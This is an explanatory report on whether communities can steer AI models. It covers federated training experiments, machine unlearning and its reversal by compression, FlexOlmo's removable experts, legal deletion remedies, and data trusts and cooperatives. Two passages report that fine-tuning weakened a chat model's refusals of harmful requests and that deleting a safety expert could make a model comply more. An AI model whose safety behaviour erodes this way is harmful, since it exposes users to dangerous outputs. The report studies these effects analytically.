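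EXP-001 may show the same problem. When jneums asked the survey questions in Arabic instead of English, with the same articles and model, the advantage of the text about values rose from +0.028 to +0.140. The Arabic figure varied too much between repeats to be significant. If the difference is real, what the model learned from Arabic text showed up mainly in Arabic, and an Egyptian who wrote to it in English would see less of it.

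A community may also have reason to add its text early in training. *Alignment Pretraining*, a 2025 study, looked at text about AI in a model's early training data and argued that it affects how well the model behaves later. One reader of the study asked whether the effect came from what the texts said or from when the model saw them. Tapestry's partners would want to know, because most of them will start with a base model that someone else has trained. If timing matters a great deal, a community's text may have less effect when it is added late.

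### What a partner would have to control

A partner that wants to change behavior probably needs to control post-training as well as its data. In the last run of EXP-001, the text about values had a measurable effect on the base version and none on the chat version, which suggests that Alibaba's post-training either hid the effect or made it too unstable to detect. Cohere (2026), a Canadian AI company, found that in popular training datasets, the post-training data had much less cultural diversity than the data from earlier stages. So a partner that trains a base model on its own literature and law may undo part of that work if it then uses a standard set of instructions and answers to turn the model into a chatbot.

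Tapestry's plan gives partners this control. The AI Alliance's *Sovereign Alignment Work Group* makes each participant responsible for its own preference data, instruction tuning and post-training, which can include training a model on written principles. A partner could ask its members which of two answers is better and why, so that the model can learn their reasons too. This is much more work than supplying text, because somebody has to write realistic requests, recruit judges who represent the community and decide what to do when they disagree.

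A partner would also need a say in the tests. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site, another of the project's groups will define what evidence participants must produce before the project accepts a claim of cultural alignment. If surveys are enough evidence, the project could certify a model whose behavior hasn't changed. A better test would give community members answers from before and after the training, without telling them which is which, and ask which advice they would follow. The alignment work group asks what evidence would show that behavior had changed and not only "surface style".

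Training on a community's data may also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. In run 9 of EXP-001, the chat model's score on a test of these refusals fell from 1.00 to 0.88 after training on the text about values, and it failed the test. The base model showed no such drop in run 10. jneums concluded that the training had eroded Alibaba's safety training and that the subject of the text didn't matter. A partner that changes a chatbot's values may therefore have to repeat its safety training. Somebody also has to decide which refusals every derivative must keep and which ones a partner may change. The work group lists this as an open question. Advice on abortion or blasphemy could fall into either category.

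A partner also can't do all this just once, because its adaptations, like personal adapters, may stop working when the consortium replaces the base model. It can avoid this by keeping the old base, but that leaves it with a less capable model.

All of these powers apply to a partner's own derivative. Only the further training on local text feeds back into the shared base, while the post-training, which seems to matter more for behavior, stays with each partner. A country that can pay for judges, engineers and processors could end up with a chatbot that reflects its priorities. A small language community without that money would have to use another partner's derivative, with whatever values that partner chose, even if the community's texts had helped train the base.

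## Can data holders take their data back out?

A small language community that joins a federated project never hands over its texts, so if it leaves, the organizer has no files to return. The community would want the organizer to remove the texts' effect on the model's weights. If that effect remains, the community's threat to leave is much weaker.

### Why removal is hard

Training on a record slightly changes a large share of the model's weights, so the record is not stored in any one place. Every later change starts from the weights that earlier changes produced.

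An organizer that has logged every update might try subtracting the departing party's share. Take a single weight that starts at 0 and two parties with equal influence. The first party's data favor 1 and the second's favor 0. In each round, both parties move the weight halfway toward the value they favor, and the server averages their updates:

| Round | Weight at start | First party's update | Second party's update | Weight at end |
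|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.375 | −0.125 | 0.375 |

The first party then leaves. Averaging halved each of its updates, so together they added 0.4375 to the weight, and subtracting that amount leaves −0.0625. If the first party had never joined, the weight would have stayed at 0. The subtraction overshoots because the second party's update of −0.125, which was a reaction to the first party's influence, is still in the model.

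Longer training increases the error. The weight settles near 0.5, where the first party pushes it up by 0.25 in every round and the second pushes it down by the same amount. After that, each round adds 0.125 to the error.

The reliable way to remove data from a trained model is to retrain it from scratch without that data. This is very expensive for a large model, and in a federated project all the remaining parties would have to repeat their work.

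### What machine unlearning achieves

Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) defines it as selectively removing learned knowledge without significantly harming a model's overall performance. Typically, the developer trains the finished model a little further so that it is less likely to produce the unwanted text, while trying to keep the rest of its behavior the same.

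Researchers usually check unlearning by testing the model on the removed material straight afterwards. But companies often compress a model before using it, by rounding its weights to fewer bits, and this can undo the unlearning. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Rounding to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding to 4 bits brought back forgotten content, even in models that had passed an audit at higher precision. No method combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to 4-bit rounding.

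*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) explains why compressing a model can undo unlearning. In a model of this size, unlearning may change a typical weight by about 0.000001, while neighboring 4-bit values are about 0.00084 apart. Nearly every weight therefore rounds to the same value as before, and the compressed model is almost the same as the original. The paper cites earlier work in which compression restored up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge, and it proposes making each change large enough to survive the rounding.

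Some newer methods withstand rounding better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that books removed with its method stayed forgotten after the model's weights were rounded to 4 bits. The method worked less well on news articles, where rounding raised the model's score for reproducing them word for word from 1.1 to 5.8 and its score for knowledge of their contents from 19.4 to 28.8.

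Compression is one way to test whether a model retains removed material, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) describes two others. In relearning, a tester trains the model on part of the removed material and checks whether the rest comes back. In probing, a tester looks for traces of the material in the model's internal activity.

All these tests look for particular content. A community that leaves over values would want to know whether it still influenced the model's priorities, and there may be no passage or fact to test for. The community would also need the organizer's cooperation. Most unlearning methods need examples of what to forget, and in a federated project only the departing community has them, so it would have to help remove its own data's influence.

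### How FlexOlmo keeps contributions separate

FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by keeping each data owner's contribution in a separate part of the model from the start. A team led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, introduced it.

The design is a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to the ones before it, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that chooses which experts process each token. Developers normally train the experts and router together on all the data.

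FlexOlmo builds the mixture from experts that never trained together:

1. The organizer trains a public model on public data. Ai2's had 7 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens. This model is the anchor, the fixed starting point for everyone.
2. Each data owner downloads the anchor and adds a second expert next to the public one. The owner trains the new expert and its router entry on its own data, and leaves the public expert and the shared layers, such as attention, unchanged.
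3. The owner sends back the new expert and its router entry, and keeps the data.
4. The organizer places all the experts side by side and stacks their entries to form one router.

An expert's router entry is a list of numbers, rᵢ. If x is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, the expert's score for that token is

sᵢ = rᵢ · x

which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The router picks the experts with the highest scores, four out of eight in the full model, and mixes their outputs. Each chosen expert's share is e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(s) over all the chosen experts.

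The owner of the news data never sees the math expert, but the two experts' scores are comparable because both owners trained against the same frozen public entry. Each new entry starts as an average of numerical summaries of 1,000 of the owner's documents, so it already points toward that kind of text. Training also subtracts a fixed amount from the new expert's score, which makes the expert specialize in text that is clearly its owner's kind. In a test with four experts, leaving out this coordinated training lowered the average test score from 46.7 to 38.8, slightly above the public model's 36.9.

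Withdrawing an owner's data means deleting the expert trained on it and that expert's router entry. Suppose the router uses only the two highest-scoring experts, and a token in a news story scores 2 for news, 1 for public and 0.2 for math. The news expert's share is 0.73 and the public expert's is 0.27. Without the news expert, the public expert's share is 0.69 and the math expert's is 0.31. The model works immediately, without retraining. The expert that learned from the news data is gone, so compressing the model cannot bring it back.

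An optional training step may make removal incomplete. Each owner can pick out public documents that resemble its own, and the organizer then trains the combined router on them. This training adjusts the other experts' entries to account for the news expert, so a faint trace of it may remain after it is removed.

Router training may also matter more than "optional" suggests. In the paper, it raised the eight-expert model's average score from 51.3 to 52.4. But the model card for Ai2's *Flex-public-7B-1T* lists a released seven-expert version that averaged 39.3 without router training, worse than the public model alone, and 52.0 with it. If the released version is typical, owners depend on whoever trains the router to make their experts useful.

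### What each owner can take away

The team used seven data sets to stand in for restricted ones: news, creative writing, math, code, academic papers, educational text and Reddit posts. The researchers acted as the owner of every data set. The full model had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion of them for each token. The team tested it on 31 tasks.

Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. That figure is hard to reconcile with their main results, where the average score rises from 42.4 to 52.4, or 24%. They also report a 10.1% improvement over the best earlier method of merging separately trained models, which matches their results. In the smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, compared with 46.3 for an ordinary mixture trained on all the data with the same computation. With twice the computation, the ordinary mixture scored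 51.5.

When the team removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed at unrelated tasks. The team tested only this one withdrawal, but the public model's scores give a rough idea of what other owners could take away:

| Task | Public model | All eight experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 | 4.7 |
| Understanding scientific papers | 48.1 | 54.3 | 6.2 |
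| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 | 14.4 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 | 16.1 |
| Math | 8.2 | 48.5 | 40.3 |

The owner of the math data could seriously damage the model by withdrawing that data. A news publisher could probably lower the model's score by only about five points, because the model had already learned to write news from public text.

Ai2 (2025) presented easy withdrawal as an advantage, and its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, said an owner could "opt out of the system without any major damage". This helps owners who only want to leave, but not those who want to bargain. If an owner uses a contractual right to have data removed from an ordinary model, the organizer may have to retrain the whole model, and might concede a lot to avoid that. FlexOlmo makes the same right much easier to honor, so an owner gains less leverage by threatening to use it.

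Joining also carries some risk for the owner, because outsiders may be able to extract training data from an expert. To measure this, Shi and colleagues took the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 math documents and had the model continue each one ten times. FlexOlmo produced a near copy of 0.7% of the documents. The math model alone did so for 1.6%, and a public model not trained on the math data did so for 0.1%, presumably because some continuations are easy to guess. The team recommends that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy when training their experts.

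The router entry can leak information too. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that the entry starts as an average over the owner's private documents, which roughly reveals their topics, and proposes blending in public documents to hide them.

### Whether the off switch gives owners a say in values

An owner's expert affects only part of the model. Ai2 chose the anchor and the public data it was trained on, and every owner has to build on that anchor. An owner also doesn't control the other experts, which take over when its own expert is removed.

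FlexOlmo's experts mostly cover different subjects or kinds of writing, so the router can usually choose between them based on the text. But two communities that disagree about frankness and tact may write about the same things. When a user asks for advice about a family quarrel, the request gives the router little basis for scoring one community's expert above the other's, and with equal scores it would blend them equally. If the community that prefers tact then removed its expert, the model would become franker, as it would after an ordinary data strike.

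The separation is also weakest in post-training, the stage that matters most for a chatbot's values. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with FlexOlmo's, tried to extend the method to post-training and found that freezing the shared layers no longer worked. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 with those layers frozen and 46.4 when some could change. The team suspects that early training mainly adds knowledge, which an expert can hold, while post-training changes broader behavior, which also depends on the shared layers.

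Morrison and colleagues let each expert's training change some of the shared layers, then average the different versions. Deleting an expert from the merged model therefore leaves its contribution to that average behind. If the organizer had kept the separate versions, it could fix this by averaging again without the departing expert and retraining the router. This would work better than subtracting updates in federated learning, because each expert trains without being influenced by the others. Morrison and colleagues tested adding and upgrading experts, but not removing them.

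One of their experts was for safety, which here meant refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Adding it raised the model's safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and barely changed its math and programming scores. So a contributor may be able to supply a removable part of a model's values. But anyone who runs the model could remove that part, which would probably make the model comply with more harmful requests.

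Whoever controls the anchor can also replace it and so force every owner to retrain its expert or drop out. Morrison and colleagues note that upgrading the anchor currently means retraining all the experts.

### After the weights are public

Deleting an expert from one copy of a model doesn't remove it from other copies. Ai2 promises in its model card that contributors can deactivate their data at any time, but the card also links to the experts, which anyone can download. A data owner can ask Ai2 to switch off an expert on its own servers, but has no technical way to switch it off on anyone else's.

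Researchers in Denmark have shown that others can compress published experts without the original data or further training. For *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), they downloaded six experts, calculated how each differed from the public expert, and kept only the most important part of each difference as a small adapter. The best resulting model had 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion, and averaged 47.18 on their tests, compared with 45.46 for the full-size version. If an owner withdrew its expert now, this smaller version would still contain much of what the expert had learned.

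The team had to leave out the educational text expert because it was not publicly available. An owner therefore keeps more control by never publishing its expert than by publishing it and withdrawing it later. Taking data back is harder in ordinary federated learning, because participants download the shared model in every round and each may keep a copy shaped by the others' data.

An owner could keep the ability to shut off its expert by running it on its own machines and letting the rest of the model send tokens to it. This would be very slow. FlexOlmo has 32 layers, so each token might have to make 32 trips to the owner's machines. If each trip took a twentieth of a second, an answer of 100 tokens would take almost three minutes. It would be more practical for one host to run the whole model and keep all the weights private, but then the owners would have to trust that host to honor their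 withdrawals.

The approach has begun to spread beyond Ai2. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes how Danish Foundation Models, which develops open language models for Danish, based its architecture on FlexOlmo. The project's premise is that models for languages with fewer resources will fall behind unless people outside the well-funded commercial laboratories build them. Contributors to such a project might well want the right to withdraw their data, but if the project publishes its weights, withdrawal will mostly affect future versions.

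### Removal by law

The law can require a removal that the technology does not provide. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have organizations erase their personal data. Khan and Sohel say the purpose of unlearning is to comply with such rules, and *Forgetting That Sticks* goes further, calling unlearning legally required.

The right to erasure covers only personal data. It could apply to a model that reproduces someone's medical history, but research on compression suggests that a company might remove the history, pass an audit, and then release a smaller version of the model that reproduces it again. The right would rarely help a community that objects to a model's priorities, since a dialect or a shared sense of tact is not personal data.

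The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete whole models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had illegally collected data from Facebook users. In 2021, a settlement gave the photo app company Everalbum 90 days to delete any models it had developed "in whole or in part" with illegally collected user data. The FTC later proposed a settlement with a similar requirement for an education technology company it accused of violating children's privacy (CyberScoop).

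The words "in part" make this a severe remedy, because a company can lose an entire model over a small share of its training data. A company with a modular model like FlexOlmo might argue that it has to delete only the affected expert.

The legal basis for requiring model deletion is uncertain. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, three lawyers who analyzed the early cases, note that the FTC settles the vast majority of its cases and can often get settlement terms that a court might not order. They expected it to keep seeking model deletion unless a court ruled that this exceeded its authority.

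Law360 reports that the FTC could be moving away from deletion, a common remedy under its former chair, Lina Khan, in settlements with companies including General Motors, Weight Watchers and Amazon. Commissioner Mark Meador said that the agency had not ruled out any options, but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement over data practices with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas that did not require them to delete any data.

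Even an enthusiastic regulator would give data holders little leverage over a model's values. The FTC decides which cases to bring, so people whose data a company misused cannot offer to drop a case in return for changes to the model. The remedy also applies only if the company obtained the data improperly. A hospital that willingly joined a federated project and later disliked the model's priorities could not use it. The hospital would need a contract, signed before training began, stating what the organizer must delete or retrain if the hospital left and what would happen to copies others already had.

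## What data trusts have achieved

A hospital can hire lawyers to negotiate such a contract, but its patients can't each do the same. Supporters of data trusts want a trustee to negotiate for patients. People would give the trustee their rights over their data, and the trustee would decide who may use the data and on what conditions.

Data trusts are modeled on the trust in English law, in which a trustee holds something of value for the benefit of others. Trusts go back to the fourteenth century, when crusaders transferred their land to other people before leaving. If they couldn't get it back, the ordinary courts gave them no remedy, but a separate court of equity did. In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), the legal scholar Delacroix and the computer scientist Lawrence proposed using trusts for personal data.

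A trustee has a stricter duty than most people who handle data. Ordinary negligence law requires only reasonable care, but a trustee owes the trust's members undivided loyalty. Trustees may accept a salary, but they may not otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If members sue, trustees have to show that they acted loyally, and a court can intervene on the members' behalf.

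This standard would rule out most organizers as trustees. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, suggested that companies that collect data could accept limited duties of this kind in return for incentives such as tax breaks. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a company can't be loyal to its users and also maximize what their data earns for shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who gets a commission on the drugs she prescribes.

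In one version of a data trust that Delacroix and Lawrence describe, the data stay where they are and the trustee controls only the rights over them. This would suit federated learning, since a trustee could decide which training runs the members' devices join.

### The case for many competing trusts

Delacroix and Lawrence want people to have a choice of trusts. One might open its members' data to medical researchers, another might seek the highest payment, and a third might take as few risks as possible. People could switch when their priorities changed. They could also decide in advance whether to share their data with medical researchers, a decision patients now often face while waiting for a diagnosis.

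For this to work, a trustee has to be able to move members' data to organizations it approves of and make others delete their copies. But deleting records doesn't change a model already trained on them, so a trustee who objects to a model's behavior has the most power before training starts, or when the developer needs data for the next version.

Competition also divides the members' bargaining power. Ten rival trusts with 3% of users each would have to act together to do as much damage as the 30% data strikes described earlier. Delacroix and Lawrence expect trusts that reflect many people's wishes to grow and gain influence over companies. That would help with bargaining, but a community with unusual priorities might then have to choose between a powerful trust with different priorities and a weak one that shares its own.

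### Rights, property and money

Some lawyers doubt that anyone can hold data in trust. A 2019 report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded that data "is not capable of constituting property in the legal trust sense". Unlike land, data can be copied, so many people can hold it at once, and a holder often can't stop others from using a copy.

Delacroix and Lawrence answer that a trust holds rights, whether or not those rights concern property. For example, a lawyer who keeps clients' money in a bank account holds a right to payment from the bank. A data trustee could likewise hold people's rights under the General Data Protection Regulation to see, move and delete their data.

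This deals with the property objection, but it limits a trust's power to the rights its members can transfer to it. Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge that European law let people authorize a non-profit to file complaints for them, but did not let them transfer their rights of access, portability and erasure. They thought allowing that transfer would take new legislation. The question was still unsettled in 2021, when the Data Trusts Initiative (2021), which funds research and pilots, paid for a study of it.

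The rights also have limits. Researchers can refuse to delete records if deletion would seriously impair their work. The right to move data covers what a person provided, including data collected passively, but not conclusions a company has drawn from it, such as a credit score. None of these rights gives anyone a say in what a model learns to do, so a trustee would have to bargain for that.

Bargaining takes money and expertise. Delacroix and Lawrence ask who would pay for trustees' liability insurance, whether the public should fund trustees as it funds doctors, and whether a regulator should set training requirements and a code of conduct for them. They also worry that only people who already understand data would join, so trusts would mostly help those who are least vulnerable. They consider enrolling everyone else in a default trust, as some countries do with pensions, but warn that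 this would be paternalistic and that people would need to be able to leave easily.

### Three kinds of control

Trustees might control access to the data, the terms of use, or the objective of training. Trustees who control access can keep the members' data out of training, and those who control the terms of use can limit who uses the finished model and for what. Only control over the objective changes how training measures error, for instance whether a tactful answer counts as better than a frank one.

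If a developer badly needs a trust's data, the trustee can trade control over the data for some control over the model by granting access on condition that members help judge the model's answers. The best evidence of this power would be a training project that a trust refused or made the developer change.

### The Urban Data Trust in Toronto

The best-known proposal for a data trust came from Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It planned to build a neighborhood full of data-collecting sensors on 12 acres of Toronto's waterfront. Its partner was Waterfront Toronto, a non-profit corporation that the federal, provincial and city governments had created to redevelop the area. Residents objected to the surveillance, and in June 2019 Sidewalk Labs published a plan that included an Urban Data Trust.

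The trust would have had wide powers. Sidewalk Labs' *Digital Innovation*, a chapter of the plan, required an in-depth review of any proposal to collect or use "urban data", roughly meaning data gathered in public or shared spaces. Applicants would have had to explain their purpose and the likely effects on the community. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Sidewalk Labs' Proposal* (2019), a letter to Waterfront Toronto's chairman, the trust could have approved or rejected any proposal. It could also have audited companies and removed their sensors. So it could have refused to let a company train a model on urban data for a purpose it disliked, but it could not have chosen a different purpose for the model.

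However, it would not have been a trust in the legal sense, as Sidewalk Labs acknowledged. Only one of its five board members would have represented the community. The commissioner noted that people affected by its decisions might have had no recourse, because they would not have been parties to its contracts. Scassa (2020), in *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing*, adds that each agreement to collect or use data would have included a fee to cover the trust's running costs. The trust would therefore have had a financial reason to approve proposals.

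Scassa, a law professor who sat on a panel advising Waterfront Toronto, also thinks the definition of urban data covered too much. A community group using an app to count park visitors would have needed permission. But the definition left out data that people provide through apps and services. The commissioner worried about one proposed app that would show transport options and take payments, because it could reveal nearly everywhere a person went in the area.

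The commissioner's most basic objection was that Toronto's elected government would have had to ask a non-profit for permission to collect data, including data the law might require it to collect. The trust might also have approved projects that the commissioner later found illegal. Botero Arcila (2025) argues that the proposal was incompatible with Canadian data protection law.

Sidewalk Labs dropped its plan for the trust in October 2019 to keep the project alive. Waterfront Toronto would lead all digital governance instead, according to its *Overview of Realignment of MIDP Threshold Issue Resolution*. Joe Cressy, a city councillor on Waterfront Toronto's board, told The Logic that this "puts the responsibility where it ought to be: on government" (*Breaking down the deal between Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto*). Sidewalk Labs canceled the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.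 The trust was never created, so it had no influence on any model.

### Six British pilots

The ODI ran three pilots with government funding from December 2018 to March 2019. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that had co-written the report on data and property, the first looked at sharing video and audio of wildlife to help reduce illegal trade, and the second looked at reducing food waste. The third, with Greenwich council and the Greater London Authority, looked at data on energy use, parking spaces and charging points for electric cars.

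These pilots tested whether a trust could make data easier to share, which is a different aim from giving people the power to refuse. Delacroix and Lawrence doubt that frameworks for sharing data between organizations have much in common with legal trusts. According to DataIQ's *ODI study reveals huge appetite for data trusts*, the main finding was that many organizations wanted to explore data trusts.

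The pilots also produced advice on how a trust should make decisions. Involve (2019), a British public participation charity, concluded that no standard procedure would suit every trust. Most trusts would first define their purpose and values, then decide which data to share, from whom, for what uses and on what terms. A trust that followed this order could rule out some training objectives before sharing any data.

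The Data Trusts Initiative aimed to test the bottom-up model that Delacroix and Lawrence had proposed. According to ML@CL's *Data Trusts Initiative*, Delacroix worked with it and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded it with a donation. It announced two pilots in March 2022. One was in Brixham, a small fishing town in Devon, where the organizers planned to ask residents how data could serve local needs such as health and the environment. Gardner (2022) quotes one of the pilot's leaders, Natasha Nicholson, who hoped to build the community's capacity to use and share data securely.

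A second pilot data trust was for Born in Scotland, a study of pregnancies and the babies born from them during the 2020s. The University of Warwick's *Born In Scotland Data Trust* mentions data from new devices such as fitness trackers and glucose monitors. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) lists a third pilot, the General Practice Data Trust.

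Health records could give a trustee leverage, but these accounts describe only the pilots' goals. It is unclear from them whether any trustee refused a request for data or set conditions on a model, or whether there was a model to set conditions on.

### The Choral Data Trust

The London gallery Serpentine went further because it had a real dataset and real models. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook designed for training AI and recorded 15 British choirs singing from it. Serpentine's *Data Card* lists 483 recordings. The French music research institute IRCAM and engineers from Stability AI helped train models for the artists' exhibition *The Call*, which opened in 2024.

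*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team of curators, legal experts and an independent data steward (Ding) acted for the singers. The team held online discussions and then surveyed the singers. Of those who responded, 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on their singing for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people doing so. A single yes-or-no question about consent would have missed this difference.

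The team also asked singers to vote on possible uses of the recordings. Voters fell into three groups of opinion, two of which were wary of public sharing and commercial use. About 80% of voters (about 30 people) were interested in sharing the recordings for non-commercial projects that credited the choirs and passed on the same terms. Only 37 people voted, though the project had hundreds of singers.

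The resulting license largely follows those preferences. Under the terms published by Serpentine (2025), people may train models on the recordings for their own non-commercial art, research, education or private use. For anything else they must ask Serpentine, which can refuse or set conditions. Anyone who publishes a model trained on the recordings must use a Creative Commons license that requires credit, forbids commercial use and applies the same terms to adapted versions.

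So the singers' views affected what people may do with some models trained on their voices. The license limits how such models circulate, which consent to training alone would not do. Perry and colleagues are right that the choirs do not decide who may adapt a model, because the license lets anyone who receives a published model adapt it for non-commercial purposes. The license dates from January 2025, after the exhibition had opened, so it mainly matters for later users of the recordings.

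The license has two large gaps. It requires the user to delete the recordings when it ends, but not the models trained on them. It also doesn't restrict anything the law already allows without permission. If a country's copyright law lets developers train on recordings they can lawfully access, the choirs' terms may not bind a developer there.

Serpentine is also less independent than Delacroix and Lawrence want a trustee to be, because it commissioned the exhibition that needed the recordings. Its *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts "Trust" in quotation marks in the title. Serpentine's powers come mainly from a contract based on the singers' rights as performers. Soloists, whose voices can identify them, could also authorize Serpentine to exercise their data protection rights. A developer might challenge that authorization, because it is close to what Delacroix and Lawrence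 thought would need a change in the law.

The singers had little say over the model's objective. They read in the survey's instructions that their recordings "will be used to train an AI model", which would produce a choral voice for the exhibition and new music. Herndon and Dryhurst had already written the songs with this in mind. Ding and colleagues asked the singers at which stages they wanted more information or influence, but the legal agreements they then drew up covered matters such as permitted uses, security, credit and pay. A choir that wanted the model to preserve regional accents would have had to persuade the artists.

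### How far the eight cases got

| Case | Access | Terms of use | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Data Trust | Planned, never used | Planned, never used | Planned as a veto, never used |
| Three ODI pilots | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Three Data Trusts Initiative pilots | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Choral Data Trust | Yes | Yes | No |

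One of the eight cases therefore gained control over access and terms of use, and there is no evidence that any gained control over the objective. That count could change, because it is unclear from the accounts of the six pilots what their trustees did later.

The choirs' experience suggests that timing was part of the problem. The gallery that commissioned the project set up their trust after the artists had already chosen the project's purpose. To influence the training objective, a trust would have to exist before anyone designed the training and have enough money of its own to turn the project down.

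## What data cooperatives and community-owned models have achieved

A data cooperative is owned by the people whose data it manages. They elect its board and vote on its rules instead of relying on a trustee. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes cooperatives as businesses that a community owns jointly and controls democratically, with equal votes for all members. Cooperatives date from the 1840s and are most familiar in farming, banking and housing.

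A trustee owes members loyalty even if they never attend a meeting. In a cooperative, members have to protect their own interests by taking part, and most don't. Terras and colleagues cite earlier research in which at least 95% of members declined to be involved in running their cooperative.

### Health data in Switzerland and Spain

MIDATA, a non-profit Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, stores health data. Its *About us* explains that research groups and companies can connect phone apps to its platform, and that people with a data account choose which studies may use their data. Account holders can also become members. According to *Ethical sharing of health data in online platforms*, only members hold the keys to their own encrypted records, so even MIDATA's managers can't read them without permission.

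Members also control MIDATA collectively. They govern the cooperative's policies at a general assembly and elect an ethics board to review researchers' requests, according to a New York Times article by Zoë Hitzig, excerpted on MIDATA's *My Data* page. The board matters because members have little bargaining power when each consents individually. If a company wanted to train a model that helps insurers find healthy customers, a member could refuse, but the company could still use the records of everyone who agreed. An ethics board could reject the request on behalf of all members.

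MIDATA was still active in 2026. Its home page doesn't list its income or number of members, so its bargaining power is hard to judge. There is no evidence that its members have chosen what a model should learn.

Salus Coop, in Barcelona, had 46 members in 2017. One of its founders told Spain's parliament that the Mobile World Capital foundation and other institutions had supported its development (Saluscoop (2020)). Before writing a license for health data, the cooperative asked about 600 people to judge more than 8,000 imaginary requests for their data. Salus Coop reports how often they said yes:

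| Who wants the data | Purpose | Results | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body or university | Chronic and rare diseases | Open | 87% |
| Private company | Chronic and rare diseases | Open | 72% |
| Public body or university | Cosmetic research | Open | 71% |
| Public body or university | Chronic and rare diseases | Closed | 64% |
| All other combinations | Various | Various | 38% |

Keeping the results closed reduced support for a public project by 23 percentage points, more than having a private company run the project did. Offering incentives, including money, made no difference. The license follows these preferences. It allows only non-commercial research on chronic and rare diseases, requires researchers to share their results free of charge, and lets people change their minds at any time.

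This comes closer to giving members control over a model's objective than anything MIDATA has done, because the license rules out categories of purpose. A laboratory could not use the data to train a model for cosmetic surgery. But within the permitted categories, researchers would still decide what to predict and which errors mattered most. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a model under the license, or whether the cooperative still operates.

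### Drivers and artists

Driver's Seat, a cooperative founded in 2019, served American drivers who worked through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. Its free app recorded their hours, trips and pay, then showed them when and where they earned most. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reported that the cooperative sold combined data to local governments. The DRK Foundation's *Driver's Seat* profile says the buyers would use it for planning, policy and enforcement.

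The Driver's Seat app had more than 5,000 users by December 2022, up from 2,000 fifteen months earlier, and had tracked over 5 million trips. Drivers reported earning 13% more on average, according to Orchi's *Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands*. That figure may overstate the gain, because Orchi was writing for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the project, and drivers whom the app didn't help may have stopped using it. Users could become members, eligible for a share of any profits and a seat on the elected board.

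By March 2024, the Platform Co-op Directory described Driver's Seat's work in the past tense. It listed ten members, which may mean only the staff, and gave finding funding and competing for market share as the cooperative's difficulties. Driver's Seat seems to have stopped or nearly stopped operating by then.

Driver's Seat chose to have its own software calculate drivers' earnings, but the models that set pay and assigned trips belonged to the companies. The companies had data on millions of drivers, so losing the data of 5,000 would hardly have affected those models.

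Another cooperative, the Drivers Cooperative in New York, tried to replace ride-hailing companies with a service owned by its drivers. By mid-2021 it had raised only about $300,000, mostly as debt, while its rivals had years of venture capital. *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026) describes how the cooperative's later attempts to grow separated its members from the platform they were supposed to own.

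The TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative despite its name, began in 2023 when a gallery closed and returned its assets to its artists. Perry and colleagues explain that each studio keeps its own archive, with copies on other members' machines in case one fails. Members vote every quarter on who looks after the shared system and how, and the cooperative redistributes a commission on sales once a year. It was still operating in 2026. Its members vote on the archive and its upkeep, but they have no equivalent vote on a model trained on their work.

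### A cooperative that trains its own models

READ-COOP, a cooperative based in Innsbruck, Austria, owns Transkribus, a service that turns images of old handwriting into searchable text. Terras and colleagues searched for a year and found no other cooperative that openly develops and hosts its own AI platform. Several of these researchers work for READ-COOP or sit on its board, so they know it well but are not neutral.

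Universities developed Transkribus with €10.6 million of European Union funding, and the cooperative READ-COOP took it over when the funding ended in 2019. Membership grew from 55 at the first annual meeting to 255 in 2025. Members' fees don't cover the costs, so READ-COOP also charges users to process pages and takes on large contracts for archives. In October 2024 it had 36 employees, many of them part-time, and had processed more than 90 million images.

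Institutions can buy extra votes, up to a total of five, while a private member has one. Private individuals made up 45% of the membership in 2024, but they would have 14% of the votes if every institution bought the maximum. Participation is well above the usual level for cooperatives, but the share of votes held by members who took part in the meeting fell from 82% in 2020 to 41% in 2025.

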